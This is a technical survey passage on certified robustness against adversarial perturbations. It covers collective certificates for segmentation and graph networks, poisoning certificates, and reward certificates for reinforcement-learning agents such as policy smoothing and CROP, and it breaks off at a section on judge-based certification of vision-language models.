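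### Why equal noise gains nothing

With the same noise level σ at every pixel, the second and third lines are equal. Each Hₙ is then a ball around x with radius σΦ⁻¹(pₙ), where pₙ is the share of noisy runs that give label yₙ. Whether x′ lies inside a ball depends only on its distance from x, so an attack of length ε in any direction leaves every ball of radius ε or less at the same time.

No proof that uses only the probabilities pₙ can improve this count. The base model could change each pixel's label at a separate flat boundary, with all the boundaries perpendicular to one direction. An attack of size ε in that direction would then change the prediction at every pixel whose radius is below ε. The probabilities don't rule out such a model, so a better count requires information about which parts of the input each prediction uses.

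### Strict locality in graphs

In some models, this information follows from the architecture. Schuchardt and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a graph, for example by assigning a topic to each paper in a citation network. Each node has a list of attributes, each 0 or 1. A two-layer model labels a node using only the nodes within two links of it, which are called its receptive field. Changes outside the receptive field can't affect the label. A model in which every prediction has a small receptive field is called strictly local.

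The separate certificates come from smoothing with noise that adds or deletes attributes at random. Let kₙ be the smallest number of attribute changes that node n's certificate doesn't cover. The attacker may make r changes in total and has to decide where. If bₘ is the number of changes at node m, and tₙ is 1 when node n counts as lost and 0 otherwise, the attacker's best plan solves the following program:

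maximize Σ tₙ
subject to Σ bₘ over the receptive field of n ≥ kₙtₙ, for every node n,
and Σ bₘ over all nodes ≤ r.

The collective certificate is the number of nodes minus the maximum number of predictions one attack can change. Computing this maximum exactly is too slow for large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables in the optimization problem take fractional values. This can only raise the maximum, so the certificate remains valid.

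The gain can be very large. Suppose a graph consists of 100 groups of papers with no citations between groups, and every paper's label withstands 7 changes but not 8. For an attack of 8 changes, the naive count of robust labels is zero. But 8 changes in one group leave the other 99 groups untouched, so the attacker needs 800 changes to threaten every group.

On Citeseer, a citation network of 2,110 papers, the average number of attribute deletions that the certificate covers rose from 7 to 351. Each certificate took 0.29 seconds to compute once the separate certificates were available. When the separate certificates came from analyzing the neural network's layers instead of from smoothing, the average for attribute additions rose from 17 to 971.

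These averages don't describe a typical node, because they weight each number of deletions by the share of nodes certified at that number. A small share that survives a thousand deletions therefore raises the average a great deal. On Cora-ML, another citation network, Schuchardt and colleagues also compared the largest number of deletions at which each method still certifies at least half of the nodes. It was 6 for the naive count and 39 for the collective certificate, which is 6.5 times as many but well short of fiftyfold.

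The program can also include limits on the attacker that the separate certificates ignore. With 1,000 deleted links on Cora-ML, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the certified share of predictions.

The method fails when the attacker can add links, because a new link can bring any node into another's receptive field. Every receptive field then has to include the whole graph, and the collective certificate is no better than the naive count. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) addresses a related attack, in which the attacker adds whole nodes. It smooths over random deletions of nodes and links, some of which cut an injected node off from its target. This limits the injected node's influence even though no receptive field excludes it.

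### Soft locality in images

Segmentation networks are rarely strictly local. A pixel's label can depend on the entire image, although nearby pixels usually matter most. Schuchardt and colleagues call such models softly local, and they designed localized smoothing for them. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell, make noisy copies of the whole image with little noise in that cell and more noise in cells farther away.
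3. Segment these copies, keep only the labels inside the cell, and take the most frequent label at each pixel.
4. Join the cells into a complete map.

The noise level rises in equal steps from σ_min in the cell toward σ_max. On a grid three cells high and five wide, with σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0, it is 0.15 in the cell, 0.32 in its neighbors and 0.83 four cells away. If the network is softly local, the heavy noise in distant cells hardly affects the labels, but it makes them much harder to change by attacking those cells.

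The certificate for one prediction follows from the usual one after dividing each coordinate by its own noise level, as COMMIT does for a camera and LiDAR. If δ_d is the attacker's change to coordinate d and σₙ_d is the noise there when the model computes prediction n, the label is safe as long as

Σ δ_d²/σₙ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(pₙ))², summed over all coordinates d.

Each prediction's safe set is now an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions of nearby pixels and wide in the directions of distant ones, so predictions in different cells have ellipsoids elongated in different directions. An attack that falls outside one ellipsoid may therefore be well inside another.

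The attacker again has a budget to divide. Let b_d be the squared change δ_d², and let tₙ now be 1 for a prediction that survives. The number of survivors is at least the solution of this mixed-integer linear program, so called because some variables are whole numbers and every constraint is linear:

minimize Σ tₙ
subject to Σ b_d/σₙ_d² ≥ (1 − tₙ)(Φ⁻¹(pₙ))², for every prediction n,
Σ b_d ≤ ε², every b_d ≥ 0, and every tₙ either 0 or 1.

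The attacker can set tₙ to 0 only by spending enough of the budget to leave the nth ellipsoid.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two regions, with one pixel of interest in each. For each pixel, the noise level is 0.2 in its own region and 1.0 in the other, and 90% of the noisy runs agree on its label. If the attacker wants to defeat a pixel, the right-hand side of its constraint is Φ⁻¹(0.9)² ≈ 1.28² ≈ 1.64. A unit of budget has weight 1/0.2² = 25 in the pixel's own region and weight 1 in the other.

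To defeat the first pixel alone, the attacker puts everything in its region. This takes 25b₁ = 1.64, so b₁ is 0.0657 and the attack size is its square root, 0.256. To defeat both, the attacker needs

25b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1.64 and b₁ + 25b₂ ≥ 1.64.

Adding the two conditions gives 26(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 3.28, so the total budget is at least 0.126 and the attack size is at least 0.355.

An attack of size between 0.256 and 0.355 can change either pixel's prediction, but not both. The naive count in this range is zero because neither pixel is safe by itself. If the noise level were 0.2 everywhere, an attack of size 0.256 could change both predictions. Raising the distant noise from 1.0 to infinity would raise 0.355 only to 0.362, so a softly local model can get nearly all the benefit of a strictly local one. This assumes that the label still wins 90% of the runs with so much noise in the other region.

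For a real image, the program would have millions of variables. Schuchardt and colleagues shrink it by using one budget variable per grid cell and by rounding the right-hand sides down to a limited number of values, so that many pixels can share one variable. They also let tₙ take any value between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, at an attack size of 0.3, this relaxed program gives a lower bound of 0.58 survivors. The number of survivors must be whole, so it is at least 1, and the relaxation does not weaken the result in this example.

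### Three methods on the same photographs

Schuchardt and colleagues compared localized smoothing with center smoothing and SegCertify on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, using a U-Net segmentation network. Their version of SegCertify gives every pixel its own radius instead of one radius for the whole map, and counts the correctly labeled pixels whose radius exceeds the attack size. For each noise setting, they measured the mean IoU without an attack and the average certified radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against attack size.

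"Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification" first made U-Net strictly local by cutting each photograph into quarters and segmenting each quarter with the rest blacked out. On this model, localized smoothing had the same mean IoU as SegCertify and a larger average radius. The reported gain is up to 22.4 percentage points, although a radius is a length and not a percentage. If every pixel had the same radius r, an attacker would need a perturbation of size r to change predictions in one quarter, 1.41r for two, 1.73r for three and 2r for all four, which would raise the average radius to 54% above r.

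For an ordinary network, the results depend on how the methods divide the computation. Localized smoothing needs separate noisy copies for each grid cell, so with 15 cells each label gets only a fifteenth of the runs. The table gives the number of runs per image and the range of mean IoU in which localized smoothing offers a better combination of accuracy and radius than SegCertify. The last two rows use another network, DeepLabV3, on 50 Cityscapes street scenes.

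| Network and grid | Runs, SegCertify | Runs, localized smoothing | Mean IoU where localized smoothing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 3 × 5 | 10,240 | 153,600 | above 35.3% |
| U-Net, 3 × 5 | 153,600 | 153,600 | 52.4% to 57.8%, and above 60.8% |
| DeepLabV3, 4 × 6 | 153,600 | 3,686,400 | below 21% |
| DeepLabV3, 4 × 6 | 153,600 | 153,600 | below 11% |

The first row shows that U-Net is local enough for localized smoothing to work. In one comparison, SegCertify had a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing scored 6.1 points higher with a radius of 0.25. The gain comes from the linear program, which combines the separate certificates. With noise levels from 0.15 to 1.0, the separate certificates certified nothing beyond an attack size of 0.45, while the combined certificate reached 1.15.

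The second row is the fairer comparison, and localized smoothing mostly does worse there, partly because the number of runs limits the radius that can be certified. For a photograph with 41,500 pixels at 99% confidence, 10,240 runs can certify a radius of at most about 2.97σ, even if they all agree, while 153,600 runs can certify up to 3.72σ. SegCertify can use all its runs together, which increases its radius by up to 25%, whereas localized smoothing has to divide them among its cells.

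On Cityscapes, localized smoothing does better than SegCertify only where the segmentation is too poor to use, even with 24 times as many runs. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three causes: they trained these networks on equal noise rather than localized noise, the grid may not match the regions that the network uses, and DeepLabV3 is designed to draw on a wider area of the image than U-Net. Localized smoothing can always match SegCertify's guarantees by using a grid with a single cell, which makes the two methods identical.

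The runs also take far longer than the program. For U-Net, 153,600 runs took 70 seconds per image and the program 1.8 seconds. For DeepLabV3, the runs took 1,204 seconds and the program 2.8 seconds. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) consider the runs clearly unsuitable for systems that need fast answers.

The stated confidence of 99% is slightly too high for both methods. Schuchardt and colleagues compute a separate lower limit for each pixel's probability, with error levels from the Holm correction, which gives the least stable pixel the full α, the next α/2, then α/3 and so on. The Holm correction is valid for thresholds chosen in advance, but these limits depend on the counts. If the ten least stable pixels have clearly different probabilities and vary independently, the chance that at least one of their ten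 limits is wrong is about 3α. Dividing α equally among all the pixels would fix this with little loss, since half already have a level at most twice an equal share.

### Certifying the parts or the whole

Center smoothing came last of the three methods on the strictly local U-Net, although it is the only one that treats the whole map as a single output. Its weakness is that small disagreements at many pixels add up. If every pixel independently gets a wrong label in 5% of the noisy runs, any two noisy maps differ at about 9.5% of the pixels. Center smoothing triples this distance, so its bound is at least 28%, however small the attack. SegCertify takes a separate vote at each pixel, and the right label wins with 95%, so with enough runs it can certify every pixel up to a radius of 1.64σ.

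Center smoothing doesn't identify which pixels may change, so computing its certified accuracy requires assuming that the attacker changes the correct pixels first. If 80% of the pixels are correct and 28% may change, the certified accuracy is 52%.

When an output's parts correspond across noisy runs, certifying the parts and combining their certificates is therefore better than measuring one distance between whole outputs. Whether to combine them collectively depends on the model. Adding up separate certificates is always too pessimistic in principle, but for U-Net, estimating 15 noise distributions usually loses more than the collective count recovers.

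Graph networks suit the method better. Schuchardt and colleagues tested localized smoothing on Citeseer with APPNP, a network in which every label depends on the whole graph but mostly on closely linked nodes. They divided the graph into five clusters and, for each node's prediction, deleted attributes more often in clusters with fewer links to that node's cluster. With the same total number of runs, the best localized models were about 7 percentage points more accurate than any model with equal noise across the graph, and their average radius for attribute deletions was up to three times as large.

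Some of that gain in radius has nothing to do with locality. The older certificates for this kind of noise take too long to compute when the noise differs across the graph, so Schuchardt and colleagues devised a faster one. It uses the mean μ and the variance C of the score that the network gives to a label. If random noise flips attribute d with probability θ_d, the label is safe as long as the attacked attributes satisfy

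Σ ln((1 − θ_d)²/θ_d + θ_d²/(1 − θ_d)) < ln(1 + (μ − ½)²/C).

The condition adds a fixed weight for each attacked attribute, so it fits directly into the linear program. The weight is 2.09 if the noise flips the attribute 10% of the time and 0.57 at 30%. It is zero at 50%, because the noise then erases all information about the attribute. This certificate beats the older one for deletions, even with equal noise. It is weak for additions, because the noise must add attributes rarely to avoid swamping the graph. With a six-layer network on Citeseer, some models with equal noise were more robust to additions than those with localized noise.

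Like center smoothing, a collective certificate doesn't identify what changes, so even if 90% of the pixels keep their labels, the rest could include every pixel of a pedestrian. The program can also count how many predictions are guaranteed to stay the same within any chosen set, such as the pedestrian's pixels. But if those pixels all lie in one grid cell, they share the same noise, and their ellipsoids differ only in size. An attack outside the largest ellipsoid is then outside all of them, so the collective count equals the naive one. Localized smoothing therefore improves guarantees for large areas but not for small objects.

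### Sharing a budget without locality

Massena and colleagues obtain a collective count for segmentation without using locality or noise. They build networks whose whole list of output scores, for every label at every pixel, can move by at most L times the length of the attack. Changing the label of a pixel means closing the gap M between its two highest scores, which moves the scores by at least M/√2. The pixel's certified radius is therefore R = M/(√2·L). Changing several labels requires separate movements at separate pixels, and their squared lengths add up. An attack of size ε can defeat a set of pixels only if

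Σ R² ≤ ε², summed over the pixels in the set.

The largest such set consists of the pixels with the smallest radii, so we can find it by sorting the radii from smallest to largest and adding their squares until the budget runs out. If 10,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, an attack of size 0.05 could change all of them by the naive count, but the shared budget limits it to 25.

These separate certificates are balls of the kind that gain nothing under smoothing with equal noise. The improvement comes from the limit on the output as a whole, which the separate probabilities of a smoothed model don't provide. The method also works for small objects, because the pixels don't need to depend on different regions. Massena and colleagues applied it to polyps in images from inside the bowel and counted only the polyp pixels. The guarantee was weak, allowing the network to miss up to 61% of these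 pixels under an attack of size 0.1. They note that the bound is pessimistic because it covers every score change of the permitted length, including some that no attack on the input could produce. They suggest using receptive fields to rule some of these out.

The same reasoning applies when the shared input is the training data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies image classifiers that learn new classes from a few labeled examples, some of which an attacker may have replaced. All the test images depend on the same examples, so the attacker must choose one division of the replacements among the classes for all of them. The algorithm tries every division and counts how many test images could change their label under each. Five classes and up to four replacements give only 126 divisions, so the algorithm doesn't need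 a linear program.

On CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, this method certified 94% of the test images against four replaced examples, compared with 37% for FCert, an earlier method that certifies each image separately. Collective counting accounts for only part of the difference, because Lai and colleagues also use the class names, which the attacker can't alter and FCert ignores. In one test without an attack, their classifier was 98% accurate, while FCert was 88% accurate. The count is still pessimistic because, once the division is fixed, it assumes the attacker can choose different replacements for each test image.

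*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to language models by treating each word or word fragment a model writes as a separate classification. The defender splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned training example can change the vote of only one model, so all the test inputs share one limit on how many models' votes the attacker can change.

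For graph networks trained on data with some false labels, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) found that on several datasets the collectively certified share of nodes levels off at intermediate attack budgets instead of falling steadily as the budget grows. The plateau is clearest on Polblogs, a network of political blogs whose nodes have no attributes.

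## Certifying the total reward of an episode

Certifying an agent's action at every step also certifies its total reward, but this guarantee fails if even one step lacks a certificate. A changed action at that step may lead the agent to states that the clean episode never visited, where the remaining certificates don't apply. The guarantee fails even if changing the action wouldn't reduce the reward, as is the case at most of the vulnerable steps in Pong.

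Policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, certifies only an episode's total reward. For example, it might guarantee that the agent scores at least 150 points with a certain probability. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on that single noisy copy. It doesn't vote or average over many noisy copies, so it runs its network once per step, whereas CROP needs 10,000 runs.

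The attacker has one budget, B, for the whole episode and can save it for the steps that matter. If δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the combined length √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) may not exceed B. Many agents base each action on the last few observations, but Kumar and colleagues let the attacker and the noise alter each observation only once, when it first arrives, because an attacker who controls a sensor can't rewrite the agent's memory.

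### An attacker who reacts to the noise

If the attacker had to choose every change before the episode began, the proof for classifiers would work here too. The noise over the whole episode forms one long Gaussian vector, and the attack would shift it by a fixed vector of length at most B, so the basic inequality would apply to the event "the total reward is at least 150".

A real attacker chooses each change after seeing the game so far, which depends on the earlier noise through the agent's actions. Suppose an episode has two steps with one measurement each. If the first noise value is positive, the agent moves right and the attacker raises the second measurement. If it is negative, the agent moves left and the attacker lowers the second measurement. The attack therefore shifts half of the Gaussian distribution up and the other half down, so the distribution of attacked observations is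 no longer a shifted copy of the clean one. Even standard attacks react this way, because they compute each change from the current state.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound holds anyway. If an event has probability p without an attack, its probability p′ under any attack with budget B satisfies

p′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof replaces the attacker with simpler ones, without ever improving the worst case for the defender:

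1. Random choices don't help the attacker, because some particular sequence of choices does at least as much harm as the average. This leaves a deterministic attacker, whose change at each step is a fixed function of the game so far.
2. An attacker with budget left over can enlarge the last change until nothing remains.
3. A single change at the earlier step, along the first coordinate and with the same combined length, can replace the last two changes. The worst-case probability stays the same.
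4. Repeating this moves the whole budget B to the first coordinate of the first observation.

The final attacker doesn't react to anything, so the attacked observations again follow a shifted Gaussian and the ordinary proof applies. Kumar and colleagues call the central result the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The third step works because the worst case depends only on the ratio of the attacked density to the clean one. If zₜ is the noise plus the attack at step t, the logarithm of this ratio is

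(Σ δₜ·zₜ − B²/2)/σ², summed over all steps.

In a clean episode, zₜ is just noise, so given the earlier steps, δₜ·zₜ is normal with variance σ²‖δₜ‖², whatever the direction of δₜ. These variances always add up to σ²B², so the sum of the δₜ·zₜ has the same normal distribution however the attacker reacts. Telling attacked episodes from clean ones is therefore exactly as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose means are B apart.

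The bound is tight. Suppose that in a one-step game, the agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below some value and loses otherwise. An attack of size B on that coordinate lowers the chance of winning by exactly as much as the formula allows. The bound is the worst case over all games and agents that reach the reward with probability p. In a real game, spending the whole budget on the first observation may be a poor attack, because the first frame may hardly matter. Applying the theorem requires no knowledge of the network or the rules, and the theorem holds for games with chance events and hidden information.

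### From thresholds to an average reward

A bound on the average reward follows from applying the theorem at several reward levels. Let r₁ < r₂ < … < rₘ be the levels, with r₀ = 0, and let pᵢ be the probability that a clean episode reaches rᵢ. If rewards can't be negative, the average under attack is at least

Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − B/σ), summed over i from 1 to m.

Suppose an agent can score up to 200, and B equals σ.

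| Reward level | Probability without attack | Guaranteed probability under attack | Contribution to the guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.908 | 90.8 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.741 | 37.0 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.437 | 21.9 |

With each score rounded down to the nearest level, the average is 186.5 without an attack, and the guaranteed average under attack is about 150. A bound that used only the average without an attack and the range of 0 to 200 would guarantee 138. Using the extra levels gives a higher guarantee because it takes into account that very low scores are rare.

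To estimate the probabilities, Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 noisy episodes without an attacker. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then bounds the probabilities for all reward levels at once, with a margin of 0.014 at 95% confidence. This margin noticeably weakens the guarantee when the agent is nearly perfect. In Cartpole, the agent earns one point for each step it keeps the pole upright, up to 200. If it never drops the pole in 10,000 episodes, the inequality gives a guaranteed average of 177 for B = σ. A separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each of the 200 steps raises this to 197, and Kumar and colleagues use that method for Cartpole.

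### Four tasks

Policy smoothing was tested on four tasks, with agents trained on noisy observations. The last column of the table gives the approximate time needed to play the 10,000 episodes, calculated from the published time per episode.

| Task | Observation | Length | Reward | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 measurements | up to 200 steps | 1 per step | 20 to 35 minutes |
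| Pong, one point | 84 × 84 pixels | about 100 steps | 1 for winning the point | 1.1 to 1.3 hours |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 pixels | 250 steps | game score | 3.8 hours |
| Mountain Car | position and velocity | up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |

In Mountain Car, the action is a continuous acceleration, so no certificate can guarantee that it stays exactly the same. But the theorem applies to any event, including the car reaching the goal.

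On Cartpole and Pong, the guaranteed average was higher than the average an undefended agent achieved under an actual attack. Kumar and colleagues don't report this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

The guarantee depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds without an attack. In a win-or-lose task, an agent that wins all 10,000 test episodes has a guaranteed success rate of 99% at B = σ, 92% at 2σ and 67% at 3σ. If it wins only 9,000, the guaranteed rates fall to 60%, 23% and 4%.

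### Long episodes and limits on each step

Certificates for single actions assume a different attacker, who may change every observation by up to ε. Over H steps these changes have a combined length of at most ε√H, so the episode certificate covers this attacker if we set

B = ε√H.

For B to stay at σ, each change may be at most 0.1σ in an episode of 100 steps and 0.03σ in one of 999.

Which certificate is better depends on how evenly the agent's stability is spread over the episode. Suppose σ is 0.2 and a Cartpole agent has a certified radius of at least 0.1 at each of its 200 steps. The step certificates protect the whole reward against changes of 0.1 to every observation. These changes amount to a budget of 1.41 for the episode certificate, or seven times σ, and at that budget it guarantees practically nothing. But if the radius at one step falls to 0.01, the step certificates give no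 guarantee for changes of 0.014 per step. These changes amount to a budget of 0.2, at which the episode certificate still guarantees an average reward of 197 for an agent that never dropped the pole in testing.

If the attacker instead has a single budget for the whole episode, they may use all of it on one step. The step certificates then guarantee the reward only for budgets up to the smallest certified radius in the episode.

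Kumar and colleagues report that their certificate failed for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has scored 21 points. The theorem has to hold even for a worst-case game, in which any change can affect all future rewards. In Pong, each new point starts almost afresh, so an attacker has to use part of the budget on every point. The budget needed to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of points, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow.

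The limited number of test episodes makes this worse. If the attacker can perturb each of 21 points by up to σ, B is 4.6σ. With 10,000 test episodes and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the guaranteed probability of an outcome is then at most 0.9%, even if it occurred in every episode. For a single point perturbed by up to σ, the limit is 89%.

### CROP's three reward bounds

Wu and colleagues also published bounds on total reward in 2021, all of which hold against an attacker who may change each observation by up to ε. Two of them apply to an agent that acts on one noisy copy of each observation, as in policy smoothing.

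The expectation bound limits how fast the average reward can fall as the attack grows. If the total reward always lies between J_min and J_max, the average falls by at most

(J_max − J_min) √(2/π) · ε√H/σ.

In the earlier example with ε√H = σ, this reduces the average from 186.5 to 27, far below the 150 from the threshold method. The constant √(2/π) is twice as large as necessary, but halving it gives 107, which is still below 150.

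The percentile bound applies percentile smoothing to the total reward. The median total reward under attack is at least the clean percentile at level Φ(−ε√H/σ). In the example, this is the 15.9th percentile, so the median is guaranteed to be at least 150. Wu and colleagues found this bound much tighter than the expectation bound.

The published proofs of both bounds treat the attack as a fixed vector, so they do not cover attackers who react to earlier noise. The same inequality holds for these attackers, with B = ε√H, by the adaptive lemma.

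The third bound uses a tree search and applies to the agent that averages Q-values. Replacing the runner-up with the action ranked k + 1 in the formula for that agent's certified radius gives the attack size below which the agent still picks one of its k best actions. For a given ε, this yields a list of the actions that an attacker might cause at each state. The algorithm tries every action on the list, follows the game to the next state and repeats this there. The lowest total reward on any path through the tree is the certified bound. The algorithm then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extends the tree.

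The number of paths in the search tree can grow exponentially with the number of vulnerable steps. Three steps with two possible actions each produce at most eight paths, as long as the new paths contain no further vulnerable steps, but twenty such steps could produce more than a million. Wu and colleagues skip paths that can't lower the minimum and reuse results for states they have already explored, but the method is still practical only when few actions can change.

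The table compares the attackers and environments that each bound covers.

| Bound | Limit on the attack | Proof covers reacting attackers | Environment | Guaranteed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | B for the episode | Yes | With or without chance events | Average reward, or probability of reaching a reward |
| CROP, expectation | ε per step | No | With or without chance events | Average reward |
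| CROP, percentile | ε per step | No | With or without chance events | Median or another percentile |
| CROP, tree search | ε per step | Yes | Deterministic, with discrete actions | Lowest possible reward |

Only the tree search gives a guarantee for each episode, but it requires a deterministic environment, which is a serious limitation. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent in a deterministic game could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, which would make it immune to this kind of attack. They therefore use versions of the Atari games that sometimes repeat the previous action at random.

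In tests by Wu and colleagues, the tree search worked much better for Freeway than for Pong. In Freeway, more noise always raised the guaranteed reward under larger attacks, and the agent trained with RadialRL had the best bounds. In Pong, the guaranteed reward was above zero only for low noise and small attacks.

### Convex optimization and other kinds of attack

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average reward without splitting it into levels. It finds the lowest average reward among all probability distributions over episodes that lie within a certain divergence of the clean one. (A divergence measures how much two distributions differ.) The limit on the divergence is high enough to include every distribution that the attacker could cause. This minimization problem is convex, and its dual requires a search over only two numbers. The algorithm chooses these numbers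 using 1,000 noisy episodes and computes the final bound from 10,000 more.

For L2 attacks, they report higher guaranteed rewards than policy smoothing on Cartpole and Freeway at 99% confidence, especially for large attacks on Freeway. Calculating the guarantee for each attack budget took 0.016 seconds on Cartpole, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing.

Mu and colleagues also argue that their bound is always at least as tight as the threshold method. This can't be true if the probabilities are known exactly and every reward level has its own threshold. A single game can reach the bounds at all levels at once, so the threshold method already gives the best possible result for a given distribution of rewards. A limit on one divergence also allows distributions that no attacker could cause. In the running example, even the best divergence of the type they use guarantees only 138,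 while the thresholds guarantee 150.

Their advantage in the experiments must therefore come from the sampling or from the choice of thresholds. One possible cause is a constraint involving the lowest reward, which the published algorithm applies only to the sampled episodes. A score that never occurred in those episodes may still occur under attack. For example, when B is 3σ, an outcome with a probability of one in a million without an attack can have a probability of 4% under attack.

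ReCePS also covers L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all absolute changes instead of their L2 length. This adds less than it seems to, because the L2 length of an attack is never larger than its L1 length. A policy smoothing certificate for budget B therefore already covers every L1 attack of size B, and it gives a better bound. For B = σ, it guarantees a probability of 0.74 for an event with a clean probability of 0.95, while the L1 method guarantees 0.57. (These figures use the corrected formula from *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, since the one in ReCePS contains errors.)

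The more useful extension covers an attacker who changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. The agent adds noise to its actions by choosing a bad one with some probability, and the certificate bounds the damage from a given number of changed actions. Suppose there are two actions, as in Cartpole, and the attacker changes one of the agent's choices without knowing its random choice. If the agent chooses the bad action 10% of the time, an event with a clean probability of 0.95 may fall to 0.55. If it does so 30% of the time, the probability stays above 0.88. But an agent with this much noise also plays worse when nobody attacks it, so the event's clean probability may no longer reach 0.95.

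### Training for a larger certified reward

Observation noise also reduces performance. When Ahmed smoothed the path-finding robots with σ = 0.10, their success rate on clean observations dropped to about 65%. Training on noisy observations helps, but it doesn't directly maximize the certified reward.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to achieve a high certified reward. This reward is hard to optimize directly because computing it requires thousands of complete episodes. CAMP instead widens the gap between the two highest Q-values at each step, which makes the agent's action less likely to change under noise or attack.

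Widening the gap can also inflate the Q-values and make training unstable. CAMP therefore uses two networks. A reference network learns from rewards in the usual way, and the main network learns to choose the same actions while keeping its two highest Q-values further apart. After training, policy smoothing certifies the main network, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the approximations used in training.

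CAMP's largest gain was on Cartpole with five observations per decision. At σ = 0.4, its certified reward was twice that of ordinary training on noise for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Its certified rewards were also clearly higher in the Highway driving simulation.

The gains on Atari games were smaller. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues used noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1. The improvement was most noticeable for budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 in one-point Pong and 0.15 to 0.4 in Freeway. These attacks are small, since a budget of 0.25 spread evenly over the 100 or so frames of a Pong point changes each pixel by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

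CAMP had little effect on performance when Wang and colleagues trained and tested agents without noise. Agents trained with CAMP won 91% of the points in Pong, compared with 90% for agents trained the ordinary way, and both scored 4.00 in Freeway. On Cartpole with five observations, CAMP agents scored slightly lower (195.8 compared with 199.5). Training with CAMP took about twice as long for most tasks. For Pong, it took 28 hours on a graphics card instead of 13.

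Wang and colleagues also measured the smallest gap between the two highest Q-values over 10,000 games of Cartpole. The gap was zero with ordinary training and never exceeded 0.0002 with CAMP. Even with CAMP, the least stable step has almost no protection, so a certificate requiring every action to stay the same would still fail. CAMP probably increases the certified reward by making actions more stable at typical steps.

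### An average over episodes

Policy smoothing guarantees nothing about any single episode. In the running example, an attack of size σ can't lower the average reward of 186.5 below 150, but it may raise the share of episodes scoring below 100 from 1% to 9%. Each of those episodes could end with a reward of zero without violating the certificate. An agent can't check this certificate during an episode, although it can check the radius of a single action. The certificate comes from test episodes played in advance, so it applies only if the deployed environment has the same rules, chance events and starting states as the test environment.

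The 2026 paper *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes. For a total reward R and a negative number β, the measure is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where E stands for the average over episodes. Near β = 0, it is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times the variance, so it penalizes unpredictable results. The paper uses the same kind of convex optimization as ReCePS. It assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, but the adaptive lemma makes this assumption unnecessary.

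The thresholds of policy smoothing can bound this measure too, because it rises when more episodes reach each reward level. With β = −0.01, the running example has a value of 179 without an attack and is guaranteed at least 127 under attack. This drop is larger than for the plain average because low scores become more common.

The paper also reports results for agents trained to maximize this measure in CartPole, the spacecraft simulation Lunar Lander and a machine maintenance problem. Moderately cautious training usually raised the certified bounds, even for the plain average, and the advantage was largest for large attacks. Too much caution lowered the bounds again. In Lunar Lander, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8.

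The maintenance problem suggests why caution helps. A machine's wear rises from 0 to 10, and the agent decides at each step whether to repair the machine. A repair costs 2 before the machine reaches the last stage of wear and 5 after that. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a certain level, and a cautious agent sets this level lower. The wear reading of a badly worn machine is then well above the repair level, so a small change to the reading doesn't alter the decision. An agent that is too cautious repairs the machine so early that the extra repairs cost more than the added stability is worth.

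## Certifying a judgement about generated text and images

An episode can be summarized by its total reward, but a generated answer has no such number, so a certificate needs another way to decide which answers count as the same. Requiring identical wording is too strict, because a model may describe a photograph as "a dog asleep on the sofa" under one noise sample and "a sleeping dog on a couch" under another.

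The judge that Seferis and colleagues use, usually a second language model, instead sorts the answers into a few classes, and the winning class is certified in the same way as a classifier's label. They apply this to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. They add noise only to the image, so the certificate covers changes to the image but not to the prompt.

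The classes depend on the task:

- For content moderation, the judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "base forward" or "gripper open", each command is a class. The judge only has to correct typing errors.
- For open questions, the classes are groups of answers with the same meaning. The algorithm keeps a list of the answers so far, and the judge compares each new answer with the list. A match adds a vote to the earlier answer, and anything else starts a new entry.

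For open questions, the published algorithm uses the same runs to choose the winning answer and to count its votes. As with classifiers, the count needs a separate batch of runs, in which the judge compares every new answer with the winner from the first batch. The judge can also be inconsistent about which answers mean the same thing. It may match answer A with B, and B with C, but not A with C. An attack within the radius could then produce a new winner that the judge doesn't match with the original one, even though some noisy answers match both.

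### When the judge is wrong

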